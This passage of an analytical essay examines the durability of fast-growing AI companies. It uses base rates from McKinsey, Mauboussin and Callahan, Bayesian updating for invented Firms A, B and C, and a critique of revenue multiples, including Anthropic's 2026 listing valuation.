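Erhardt's data from Bulgaria help explain the gap. The firms that grew fastest in percentage terms started with fewer than three employees on average and had to grow about sevenfold to qualify. A firm that has gone from three employees to 21 would need to reach about 147 to grow sevenfold again. The firms that added the most employees started with 121 on average, and many were large firms that kept hiring.

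A company with $100 million of revenue is more like the larger firms, so it is probably too harsh to start by assuming that Firms A, B and C are "one-hit wonders". Headcount is also a poor guide to an AI company's revenue. Lovable, for example, has 146 employees and $400 million of ARR.

Fast growth can also come with a higher risk of closing. Erhardt summarises research from New Zealand in which high-growth firms died at up to four times the rate of other firms, although the survivors kept growing moderately.

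### Software companies after $100 million

The closest match for the three invented firms is a group of about 3,000 software and online companies from around the world, including ones that failed, that McKinsey followed between 1980 and 2012. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Breaking through the start-up stall zone*, 72% never reached $100 million in sales and only 3% reached $1 billion, so about one in nine of the companies that reached $100 million went on to $1 billion.

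Growth usually slowed at about the size Firms A, B and C have now reached. In McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow* (2014), half of the companies were growing by more than 60% a year before they reached $100 million. At that size, only 10% of 612 companies were still growing that fast. If both figures describe the same companies, at least four in five of the fast growers had slowed.

McKinsey found that companies still growing by more than 60% a year were eight times as likely to reach $1 billion as those growing by less than 20%, and three times as likely as those in between. Since one in nine companies reached $1 billion overall, these ratios imply that between a quarter and a half of the fastest group did, depending on how the rest were split between the two slower groups. Firm A's 300% growth on the way to $100 million does not put it in the fastest group, because the groups are based on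 growth after that point.

A company's odds of lasting are better than these, because it can fall far short of $1 billion and still earn $100 million in 2030. McKinsey also found almost no relation between a company's growth and its spending on research, sales or serving customers, so fast growth in this sample was no sign that costs were under control.

Very large companies are even rarer. McKinsey later counted 3,197 public software companies launched between 1980 and 2013, of which 19 had reached $4 billion in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached many times that amount.

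### The forecasts for 2029 and 2030

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion for 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024. That would take growth of 108% a year for five years. In *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), Mauboussin and Callahan, investment researchers at Morgan Stanley, compared that rate with the growth of American public companies with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, in 2024 dollars, between 1950 and 2024. Across 18,897 five-year periods, growth averaged 7.0% a year, and no company came close to 108%.

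A repeat of the test started from 2025, when OpenAI expected about $13 billion of revenue, and used its forecast of $200 billion for 2030. Reaching that forecast would require growth of 72.7% a year. No company starting with $10 billion to $15 billion of revenue had grown that fast in almost 3,700 five-year periods, and neither had any company starting with more than $6.5 billion.

Even with no successes on record, the true chance could be above zero. One common method sets its upper limit at three divided by the number of observations, which gives 0.08% here. But many of the observations are the same company in overlapping periods. The 18,897 observations in the first test came from 2,229 companies, or about 8.5 each. If companies recur at the same rate in the second test, it covers about 435 of them. Counting each company once raises the upper limit to 0.7%, which is still very small.

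Mauboussin and Callahan also calculate that the 108% forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. They warn that growth rates do not follow a normal curve, so this figure should not be read as a probability. About one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year, whereas a normal curve would predict almost none.

Oracle's forecast for its cloud business, from $10 billion in the 2025 financial year to $166 billion in 2030, fails the same test. Signed contracts support it, and they are better evidence than a plan. But Oracle has large contracts with OpenAI, so trouble at OpenAI would hurt both companies' forecasts.

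OpenAI has since raised its 2030 revenue target from $200 billion to more than $280 billion, according to a February report (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Reaching $280 billion from 2025 revenue would take growth of about 85% a year. Reported revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 comes to about $22.4 billion, and a fourth quarter at September's pace would bring the year to about $35 billion. From there, OpenAI would need to grow 55% a year to reach $200 billion and 68% a year to reach $280 billion. Very fast growth in 2026 has made both targets easier to reach, but reaching either would still be exceptional for a company of that size.

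Growth on this scale also depends on building enough data centres. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a database of 16,000 large projects of many kinds. Of these, 47.9% finished on budget, and only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. Data centres may do better because builders increasingly use modular designs, which have a better record than one-off designs.

### Are the leaders slowing down?

Large companies usually grow more slowly than small ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth sped up as they got larger. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the two companies' annualised revenue, which removes the effect of one taking business from the other. The last row of the table combines Anthropic's figure for October with OpenAI's for September.

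| Period | Combined annualised revenue | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Tripled | 10% |
| 2025 | More than quadrupled, to $30 billion | Over 12% |
| January to about August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 17–20% |
| About August to October 2026 | $105 billion to about $130 billion | 7–11% |

Growth in the autumn was about half as fast as earlier in the year, roughly the same pace as in 2024 and 2025. Two or three months is too short a period to draw firm conclusions from, especially after a slow summer, but Anthropic's quarterly accounts also show growth falling, from 144% to 47%.

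According to You and Bye, it is natural to assume that growth will slow from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20–30% of mature technology companies, but they leave open whether it will. They offer two explanations for the burst of growth in 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough to be widely useful around the end of 2025, much as ChatGPT did in 2022. If so, growth should fade as programmers finish adopting them. Or each improvement in the models may open up a new group of customers, and growth would then last as long as the improvements do.

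The two companies' revenue cannot keep growing at the old rate until 2030. If it tripled every year from October's level, it would reach nearly $13 trillion by the end of 2030, almost a third of Anthropic's estimate of what all the world's knowledge work was worth in 2025.

Anthropic needs far less than that. To cover its committed payments from revenue after 2027, it needs about $134 billion a year, which it would reach by mid-2029 if it grew by about 21% a year. That rate seems slow by the standards of 2026, but in Chan and colleagues' data only about one company in ten increased its sales that fast over five years, and a smaller share of the largest companies did. Anthropic's recent record should make its chances much better than one in ten.

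### The objection that AI companies have no precedent

Some people think these historical comparisons are worthless for AI, and recent underestimates of AI growth give them a good argument. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

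Todd's explanation of his forecasting errors is a problem for anyone who relies on base rates. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier pace, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the two. Progress continued at the faster pace. He was forecasting AI's capabilities rather than its revenue, but assuming that growth would return to normal would have predicted revenue even less well.

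Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, and its 2026 revenue should be about $53 billion if the fourth quarter matches October's pace. Even if revenue then stayed flat through 2030, it would have grown by an average of 63% a year since 2025. That is faster than the 55% to 60% that about one company in a thousand achieved in Mauboussin and Callahan's data.

Todd's scoring is still weaker evidence than it looks. The revenue forecasts all concern the same two companies in the same boom, so they are closer to one big surprise than to several independent ones. Revenue is also the one subject on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. His middle estimate for the leading developers at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, well above the roughly $130 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by October, though his figure may include other developers.

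### Which firm, and compared with whom

A correct forecast for the market can be useless for choosing a company. Anthropic's share of its combined annualised revenue with OpenAI rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to about 62% by August 2026. Someone who had predicted the combined total perfectly but assumed the split would stay the same would have put Anthropic at about $32 billion instead of $65 billion, and OpenAI at about $73 billion instead of $40 billion. Revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving, according to You and Bye. Growth across the industry would not have saved Jasper, however.

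Samples of famous companies are also misleading because they leave out the failures. Todd's revenue forecasts covered two firms that were already leaders, and the AI 100 lists only winners. Chan and colleagues measured how much such omissions can matter by comparing companies that stayed listed for ten years with others that dropped out after five. The median company that stayed increased its sales by 10.9% a year, compared with 8.4% for the median company that left.

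A better comparison would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as the 2021 Cloud 100, and record whether each company on it had grown, stalled, been sold or closed. Companies whose fate is unclear would stay in the total, because leaving them out would have the same effect as leaving out the failures.

Even a fairly chosen sample can give different answers depending on the starting revenue. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* lists seven American companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion of revenue in ten years or less during the past half-century. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Nvidia took eight, but almost all of its growth came in two years, when it more than doubled its revenue each year from a base of about $28 billion. OpenAI's plans look hopeless compared with Nvidia's full eight years, but less so compared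 with those two. If OpenAI doubled its revenue twice from $35 billion, it would have $140 billion in 2028 and would then need to grow only about 20% a year to reach $200 billion in 2030.

Nvidia is only one company, though, and an analyst who chooses it already knows that it succeeded. It is safer to compare each firm with several groups of companies, chosen by their size and how they sell rather than by their results, and to see how much the answer changes. For Firm B, McKinsey's software companies are a sensible starting point. Firm A belongs with other companies that sell monthly subscriptions to individuals, and Firm C with suppliers in any industry that depend on a few large customers.

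### Combining a base rate with evidence about one firm

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. All inputs to the calculation below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 companies like Firms A and B prove durable. Suppose also that 60% of the durable companies had gross retention of at least 90% at this stage, and that 15% of the others did. Then 24 of the 40 durable companies would have had high retention, and so would 9 of the 60 others. Firm B is one of those 33 companies, and 24 of them are durable, so its chance is 24 ÷ 33, or 73%. As a formula:

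Chance = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *n*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of durable companies that show the evidence, and *n* is the share of other companies that show it.

Firm A kept 48% of its revenue. If 10% of durable companies and 40% of the others had retention below 50% at this stage, Firm A's chance of being durable is 4 ÷ 28, or 14%. The table shows how both results change with the base rate.

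| Base rate | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 50% |
| 40% | 14% | 73% |
| 60% | 27% | 86% |

Firm B's odds range from about even to strongly favourable depending on the comparison group, so a single precise figure would be misleading. But its odds are well above Firm A's in every row, so an investor choosing between them does not need to settle the base rate first.

Firm B's retention figure comes from only 50 customers, so a mediocre company could match it by luck. If 25% rather than 15% of the companies that fail to last had such a figure, Firm B's chance of lasting would fall from 73% to 62%.

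Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a gross margin of 60% is twice as common among durable companies as among others. Counting it as separate evidence would raise Firm B's chance of being durable from 73% to 84%. But clients who value a product tend both to renew and to pay a good price for it, so the margin partly repeats the evidence from the retention figure, and the right estimate is somewhere between 73% and 84%.

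If the base rate is zero, the formula gives zero however good the evidence is, so Mauboussin and Callahan need a small positive base rate for OpenAI reaching its 2030 target. If that rate is 0.7%, raising the chance to 50% takes evidence about 140 times as common among companies that reach such targets as among those that miss. If it is 5%, evidence 19 times as common is enough. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in 2026, which must be strong evidence. How strong depends on how many other companies of its size nearly tripled their revenue in a year and then stalled, and there are very few cases to go on.

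## Why valuation multiples are a weak guide

A funding round also contains a forecast, and investors back it with their own money. When they pay a high price for a company whose books they have examined, an outsider might reasonably take that as evidence that the company will last. The usual way to compare such prices is the revenue multiple:

Revenue multiple = valuation ÷ annual revenue

Suppose Firms A, B and C each have $100 million of annualised revenue and have just sold new shares at a valuation of $5 billion, so each has a multiple of 50. The multiple is the same even though Firm A loses about half of its existing customers' revenue every year, Firm B loses 8%, and Firm C depends on four laboratories. For a private company, the valuation and the revenue figure are also both doubtful.

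### One price for every share

Thousands of buyers and sellers set a listed company's share price every day, while a private company's share price comes from a single negotiation and stays the same until the next funding round. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares assumes that every share is worth the same.

New investors normally receive preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. If the company closes or is sold for a low price, these investors get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If it is sold for a high price, they can convert to ordinary shares and receive the same price per share as everyone else.

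Suppose Firm B has 1 billion shares, and its newest investors paid $500 million for 100 million of them, or $5 each. The table shows the payout per share in three outcomes, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Chance | Each of the newest shares | Each of the other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer pays $7 billion | 50% | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| A buyer pays $1 billion | 30% | $5.00 | $0.56 |
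| The firm fails and leaves nothing | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | $5.00 | $3.67 |

If we ignore the time value of money, the new investors paid a fair price. The other 900 million shares lack the preference, so they are worth only $3.67 each. That makes the whole firm worth $3.8 billion rather than $5 billion, and its multiple is 38 rather than 50.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), the finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev did a fuller version of this calculation for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each company's shares from its legal filings. Their model allows for uncertainty about the company's future value and about when it will list, be sold or fail, and calculates what each class of share would receive in each case. They then found the company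 value at which the newest shares were worth exactly what investors had paid for them.

Reported valuations were on average 48% above the calculated values, and for 14 companies they were more than double. By the calculated values, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion and so were not unicorns. Some investors had much stronger protection than a simple preference. In 30% of the companies, the newest investors ranked ahead of all others, and in 15% they were guaranteed a return if the company listed.

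The payments company Square gave such a guarantee. Investors paid $15.46 a share in 2014, which implied a valuation of about $6 billion. Square listed a year later at $9 a share, and those investors received extra shares to make up their guaranteed return, while employees with ordinary shares did not.

Gornall and Strebulaev's average depends on their assumptions, especially about how much company values fluctuate, and their sample predates the AI boom. A preference is worth little when investors are almost certain to get far more than they paid. Preferences matter most for companies that could plausibly sell for less than their last valuation, such as Firm A. If Firm A's valuation were overstated by the 48% average, its multiple would be about 34 instead of 50.

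A company can also sell shares at two prices in the same round and announce only the higher one. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that Aaru, a start-up that uses AI to simulate customer research, had raised money at a headline valuation of $1 billion, although some investors had bought in at a lower one. If a lead investor puts in $40 million at a valuation of $400 million and others add $10 million at $1 billion, together they pay $50 million for 11% of the company, an average valuation of about $455 million. The announced valuation is more than twice that, so dividing it by revenue gives a multiple more than twice what investors paid on average. Aaru's case shows that such rounds happen, but not how common they are.

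### Prices and revenue from different dates

Private valuations go out of date. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* counted 857 American unicorns at the end of 2025, worth a combined $4.7 trillion on paper. On average, investors had set those valuations more than two and a half years earlier, in a very different market. Dividing a 2023 valuation by 2025 revenue gives a multiple that doesn't describe the company in either year.

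A gap of a few months between the valuation and the revenue figure distorts the multiple of a very fast grower. At 12% growth a month, revenue nearly doubles in six months, so dividing Firm A's $5 billion valuation by its revenue six months earlier would give a multiple of 99 instead of 50. Dividing an old valuation by new revenue makes the multiple too low. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 was 20.5 times its annualised revenue at the time, but only about 12 times its annualised revenue in October.

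The definition of revenue matters as much as the date. At a valuation of $5 billion, the firm whose headline revenue figure shrank from $108 million to $60 million under questioning would have a multiple of 46 on the first figure and 83 on the second. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is 12 times the annualised revenue that Axios first reported for September and 17 times the corrected figure.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the widest range of multiples. In February 2026 SpaceX, which Musk also runs, bought it at a valuation of $250 billion. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook report, puts the multiple at 78 if revenue includes the social network X, which xAI owns, and at about 500 if it includes only sales of access to xAI's Grok models. The price is also doubtful because Musk had an interest on both sides of the deal.

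In June, before Anthropic had published any accounts, PitchBook recalculated the company's valuation multiple using stricter definitions of revenue. The headline multiple was 20.5. It rose to between 22 and 28 on the revenue PitchBook expected Anthropic to recognise for the whole of 2026, and to between 28 and 39 after taking out the cloud partners' cut and any revenue from Google and Amazon. The last range is probably too high, because much of the revenue from Google and Amazon comes from their cloud customers.

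### The AI 100's 57 and 12

Buchanan reports that the companies on Newcomer and Bessemer's AI 100 list had an average valuation of 57 times ARR, while the Cloud 100's average peaked at 34 in 2021. He argues that the new figure is reasonable given the companies' growth. Their ARR grew by 480% on average, and dividing 57 by 4.8 gives about 12, which he compares with a median of 20 for the 2025 Cloud 100.

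The comparison mixes different measures. Bessemer Venture Partners' own report gives 20 as the average multiple of the 2025 Cloud 100, not the median, and does not adjust it for growth. Those companies grew by 75% on average, so dividing 20 by 0.75 gives a growth-adjusted multiple of about 27. Correcting the error strengthens Buchanan's case, because the AI companies then look less than half as expensive as the Cloud 100 relative to their growth.

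Dividing a group's average multiple by its average growth rate can give a figure far from that of a typical company in the group. For example, if one company has a multiple of 100 and growth of 100%, and another has a multiple of 14 and growth of 860%, their averages are 57 and 480%, the same as the AI 100's. The pair's adjusted multiple is therefore 12, but the first company's is 100 and the second's is less than 2.

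Dividing by growth also assumes that last year's growth will continue. A more direct approach is to calculate the multiple a year from now with the valuation unchanged. If both groups repeated their growth, the AI 100's average would fall from 57 to about 10, and the Cloud 100's from 20 to about 11. If the AI companies grew by 240%, half their previous rate, their multiple would be 17. They would need to grow by about 400% to match the Cloud 100's multiple of 11.

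The average multiple of 57 gives a small company as much weight as Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI made up half of the list's total value of $3.6 trillion, and both had multiples of about 20 or less, far below the average. High multiples were concentrated among smaller firms, whose survival is usually harder to forecast.

### Harvey, Legora and Sierra

Comparing similar companies at the same size should remove some of these problems. *AI Harness' ARR Multiples* (Tunguz, 2026) looks at three application companies that announced passing $100 million of ARR within nine months of each other. Harvey and Legora sell AI to lawyers, and Sierra sells customer-service agents.

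| Company | Passed $100 million of ARR | Valuation in the round before | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | August 2025 | $5.0 billion | 50 |
| Legora | April 2026 | $5.6 billion | 56 |
| Sierra | November 2025 | $10.0 billion | 100 |

Tunguz found that the fastest-growing company had one of the lowest multiples, so growth did not explain the differences in valuation. He concluded that investors were paying for a company's position in its category.

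Some of the multiples in the table are distorted because the valuation and revenue are from different dates. According to figures Tunguz cites, Harvey had revenue of about $75 million when it agreed to its $5 billion valuation, so investors paid about 67 times revenue. Sierra did not disclose its revenue at its September round, but it had $26 million at the end of 2024 and $100 million in late November 2025. If it grew steadily between those dates, it had about $76 million in September, and investors paid about 130 times revenue. Legora's round was still open in the month it passed $100 million, so its multiple barely changes. On these figures, Harvey's multiple is higher than Legora's, but Sierra's is still about twice as high as either.

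Something other than revenue and growth must explain Sierra's price. It could be Sierra's position in customer service or its founders' reputation. Sources' *Sierra's revenue flex* points out that one founder, Bret Taylor, also chairs OpenAI. Investors may also have seen retention or margin figures that are not public. Sierra's multiple would be good evidence of durability under the last explanation but weak evidence under the first two, and three companies are too few to choose between them.

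Tunguz added two more companies, Ramp and Decagon, and found multiples between 25 and 125 for businesses at scale. A company's multiple normally falls as it grows, but these companies mostly kept theirs while their revenue grew several times over. He warns that only nine of his fifteen data points come from companies or founders, and the other six are outside estimates. Multiples of 100 were also common among fast-growing start-ups in 2021, though he says today's companies are growing about three times as fast.

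### PitchBook's scores

If multiples measured business quality, companies that analysts rate highly should have higher multiples. Rolfes tested this on five large AI companies in March 2026. He scored each company out of ten on capital use, revenue quality, independence from computing suppliers, governance and durability of advantage. Revenue quality counted for a quarter of the total and the others for 15% to 20% each.

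| Company | Score | Valuation | Multiple of ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 8.7 | $134 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7.4 | $380 billion | 27 |
| xAI | 5.4 | $250 billion | 78 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | $840 billion | 42 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.3 | $32 billion | No revenue |

The two companies with the best scores had the lowest multiples. Rolfes judged that a dollar of Anthropic's revenue was worth about $2.20 of OpenAI's because more of Anthropic's came from businesses that were increasing their spending, yet OpenAI's multiple was about 55% higher. He concluded that the market was paying for stories about the future rather than business fundamentals.

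Part of that result comes from how he scores companies. The capital score divides ARR by all the money a company has raised, so a large funding round lowers the score while raising the valuation. OpenAI's $110 billion round in February cut its overall score by 0.4 points while its valuation rose by 68%. Rolfes also calculates that investors paid $175 billion for each of OpenAI's points and $15.4 billion for each of Databricks', but the difference mostly reflects size. If two identical companies merged, their price per point would double even though the business would be no worse.

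The scores are also partly estimates. Rolfes put Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, but the figure in the company's filing was about 900%. By June, PitchBook had raised Anthropic's score to 8.2, while the company's multiple had fallen from 27 to 20.5.

In at least one case, later events supported the scores more than the multiples. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and its listing in November. OpenAI's was almost unchanged, at $852 billion on the Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners list that month. But nobody bought enough new OpenAI shares after the spring to test that price, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks.

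### What $5 billion requires of Firms A, B and C

A multiple becomes more useful when an investor works backwards from it to the growth it requires. Suppose an investor buys shares in each firm at the $5 billion valuation and wants a return of 20% a year until the end of 2030. The shares must roughly double:

$5 billion × 1.2⁴ ≈ $10.4 billion

By then the firms should be mature enough for buyers to value them on gross profit, which unlike revenue takes account of the cost of serving customers. At 15 times gross profit, each firm would need about $691 million of it:

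Revenue needed in 2030 = $10.4 billion ÷ 15 ÷ gross margin

The calculation assumes that each firm keeps its present margin. At a 25% margin, Firm A needs far more revenue than Firm B to earn the same gross profit.

| Firm | Gross margin | Revenue needed in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | $2.76 billion | 129% |
| B | 60% | $1.15 billion | 84% |
| C | 35% | $1.97 billion | 111% |

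All three were valued at 50 times revenue, but the investor was paying 200 times gross profit for Firm A, 143 times for Firm C and 83 times for Firm B. Even Firm B's task is hard, since by McKinsey's count only about one in nine software companies that reached $100 million of revenue went on to reach $1 billion, even with no time limit.

Fifteen times gross profit is generous by the standards of listed companies. Public business-software companies traded at an average of 7.3 times revenue at the end of 2025, according to Hernandez's *Q4 2025 Enterprise SaaS Public Comp Sheet and Valuation Guide*. At a gross margin of 75%, that is just under 10 times gross profit. Tunguz (2025) found that listed AI and non-AI software companies both traded between 4 and 6 times revenue, so selling AI does not by itself raise a listed company's multiple. If a buyer in 2030 paid 10 times gross profit instead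 of 15, the required growth would rise to 154% a year for Firm A, 104% for Firm B and 133% for Firm C.

Issuing new shares raises the required growth further. If a firm sells more shares before 2030 and the new holders end up with a quarter of the company, today's investor needs the whole company to be worth $13.8 billion instead of $10.4 billion. At 15 times gross profit, that requires growth of 146%, 98% and 127%.

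Firm A would almost certainly have to issue more than that. If it kept losing subscribers and paying for new ones at its present rates, growing by 129% a year for four years would take about $4.9 billion of advertising, and the firm would earn only about $0.8 billion of gross profit. To give its present investors the return they want, it would therefore need to raise about $4 billion, or about four-fifths of its current valuation. Selling that many shares would raise the required growth rate further, and with it the advertising needed. Unless Firm A keeps customers longer or finds them more cheaply, its $5 billion valuation makes no sense, even though its multiple is the same as Firm B's.

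Randle, the Benchmark partner, gives a reason why growth like Firm B's may be more plausible than it sounds. According to 董, he values AI companies by multiplying price, number of customers and gross margin. An AI company may have no more customers than an ordinary software company, and its margin is almost certainly lower, but he thinks each customer can pay far more because it is buying work rather than a licence. Developers in Benchmark's companies spend about $3,000 a month each on Claude Code, and he suggests a customer that once paid $200,000 a year might now pay $20 million.

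If Firm B has 200 clients paying an average of $500,000, its average bill would have to rise to about $5.8 million for it to reach $1.15 billion without adding clients. Some of its clients may have that much work to hand over, but a law firm with 50 staff does not. Randle also says that a high gross margin can be a bad sign, because it may mean that customers ignore the AI features that cost money to run. That is a fair point about established software firms with a new AI feature, but it doesn't make Firm A's low margin a good sign, because Firm A's fees barely cover its costs.

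A company doesn't need any of these growth rates to be durable. If Firm B still has $100 million in revenue in 2030 at the same margin, it counts as durable, but at 15 times gross profit it will be worth $900 million, and an investor who paid $5 billion for it will have lost 82% of the money. A high multiple makes it harder for a company to be a good investment, but not to be a durable business, unless managers take on commitments to justify the price.

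### Anthropic from $965 billion to its listing

Anthropic's listing allows a comparison of its private and public prices. On 12 November, one week before the shares began trading, the AI 100 list still showed the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) sold the shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range in its earlier filing.

News reports gave several values for the company on the same day. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives $2.01 trillion at the first trade of $111.50 and about $1.75 trillion at the closing price of $97.17. The Straits Times (2026) introduces the same agency report with a value of $1.5 trillion, which fits the $83 offer price. All three values imply about 18 billion shares, so they differ because they use share prices from different times.

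The valuation in the headline of Bhuiyan (2026), *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, differs for another reason. It also uses the closing price, so it must be based on about 13.4 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options and awards, while the smaller one probably doesn't. A company's future profits will be spread over many of those promised shares too, so the larger count is usually safer for judging its price.

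Combining the values with three fair measures of revenue gives twelve multiples.

| Value of Anthropic | October's annualised revenue, $81 billion | Third quarter times four, $67.8 billion | Twelve months to September, $35.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion: close, smaller count | 16 | 19 | 37 |
| $1.5 trillion: offer price | 19 | 22 | 42 |
| $1.75 trillion: close | 22 | 26 | 50 |
| $2.01 trillion: first trade | 25 | 30 | 57 |

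The highest multiple is more than three times the lowest, even for a company with published accounts and publicly traded shares. A private company's multiple is unlikely to be more precise.

The share count also affects how much the price rose after May. Anthropic's valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, but part of that is the money it raised. Besides the public sale, it sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. If the 18 billion shares include the 1.4 billion new ones, the older shares were worth about $1.38 trillion at $83, or 43% more than in May. On the smaller count, they were worth about $0.99 trillion, only 3% more. Private valuations normally use the larger count, so 43% is the better estimate. Annualised revenue rose 72% between late May and the end of October, so investors were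 paying less per dollar of revenue.

The seven private buyers are weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than the public ones, because most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing, or supply the firms that do. A supplier might accept a high share price if it expects the money to come back as orders.

In June, PitchBook estimated that Anthropic would need free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. It assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that free cash flow will grow by 3% a year after 2030, which makes a company worth its yearly free cash flow divided by 9%. At 12% a year, $965 billion grows to about $1.52 trillion in four years, and 9% of that is $137 billion, just above PitchBook's range. If Anthropic kept 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, it would need revenue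 of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to reach that range.

At the offer price of $1.5 trillion, the same method requires annual revenue of roughly $535 billion to $700 billion. To get there from October's $81 billion a year, Anthropic would have to grow about 60% to 71% a year for four years. It grew faster than that in 2026, but companies of its size have almost never sustained such growth for that long. It needs only about $134 billion a year to cover its committed payments from revenue after 2027, and less than that to be durable as defined here.

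Professional estimates of Anthropic's value differed even more than the multiples. The research firm New Constructs said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). At the price of its first trade, the company was worth 14 times that.

### What a multiple can show

The best defence of multiples is that they summarise informed opinion. A lead investor sees cohort tables, contracts and margins that outsiders don't, and risks its own money. Investors also need a way to compare young companies that have no profits to value. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2025), from the software-investing newsletter Clouded Judgement, calls revenue multiples "a shorthand valuation framework" and says that investors usually base them on the revenue they expect over the next twelve months. This makes fast-growing companies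 look much cheaper. If Firm B's revenue were to grow by 150% next year, its multiple on that basis would be 20 rather than 50.

Anthropic's history supports the defence. In February 2026 it was valued at $380 billion, which was 27 times its annualised revenue of $14 billion and more than three times the average multiple for listed business-software companies. By October its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, and the February price was less than 5 times that. The investors who paid that price had judged the company's prospects well, and anyone who refused because of the multiple would have missed one of the fastest rises on record.

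Well-informed investors can still misprice a whole market at once. The Cloud 100's average revenue multiple fell from 34 in 2021 to 20 in 2025, so a company bought at 34 times revenue and later valued at 20 had to increase its revenue by 70% to keep the same valuation. Investors in 2021 had the same access to private accounts as investors today, but they still paid prices that only a generous market would support. Aspiring for Intelligence's *What's Happening in the Private AI Tech Markets?* describes investors "pricing forward" on the assumption that growth of 100% to 300% or more a year will continue, and raises the question of how much of the revenue will recur. If most investors make the same assumption, their agreement is little evidence that it is correct.

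Investors' aims also differ from those of someone judging durability. A venture fund can lose its whole stake in most of its companies and still do well if one grows a hundredfold. A firm with a 10% chance of being worth $100 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing has an expected value of $10 billion. It is a bargain at a valuation of $5 billion, even though it will probably not exist in 2030. Its multiple could be higher than that of a firm almost certain to last, without either being mispriced.

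Multiples are most informative for comparing similar companies on the same date, using the same definition of revenue. If Firm B's closest rival had the same margin and growth but had just sold shares at 25 times revenue instead of 50, an outsider would have good reason to ask why investors valued the two so differently. A fall in a company's own multiple between rounds can also be a warning, unless its price has simply lagged behind its revenue, as Anthropic's did. Even for a single company, it is useful to work out the growth its multiple requires and compare that with how fast similar companies have grown in the past.

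A high price can also improve a company's chances by making money cheaper to raise. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion before fees from its two share sales, roughly twice what the midpoint of its original price range implied. The extra money almost closes the $60 billion gap Anthropic would face by the end of 2030 if its revenue settled 25% lower. Firm A could raise the $188 million it needs to stay open until then by selling less than 4% of its shares at a $5 billion valuation, but the money wouldn't make its customers stay.
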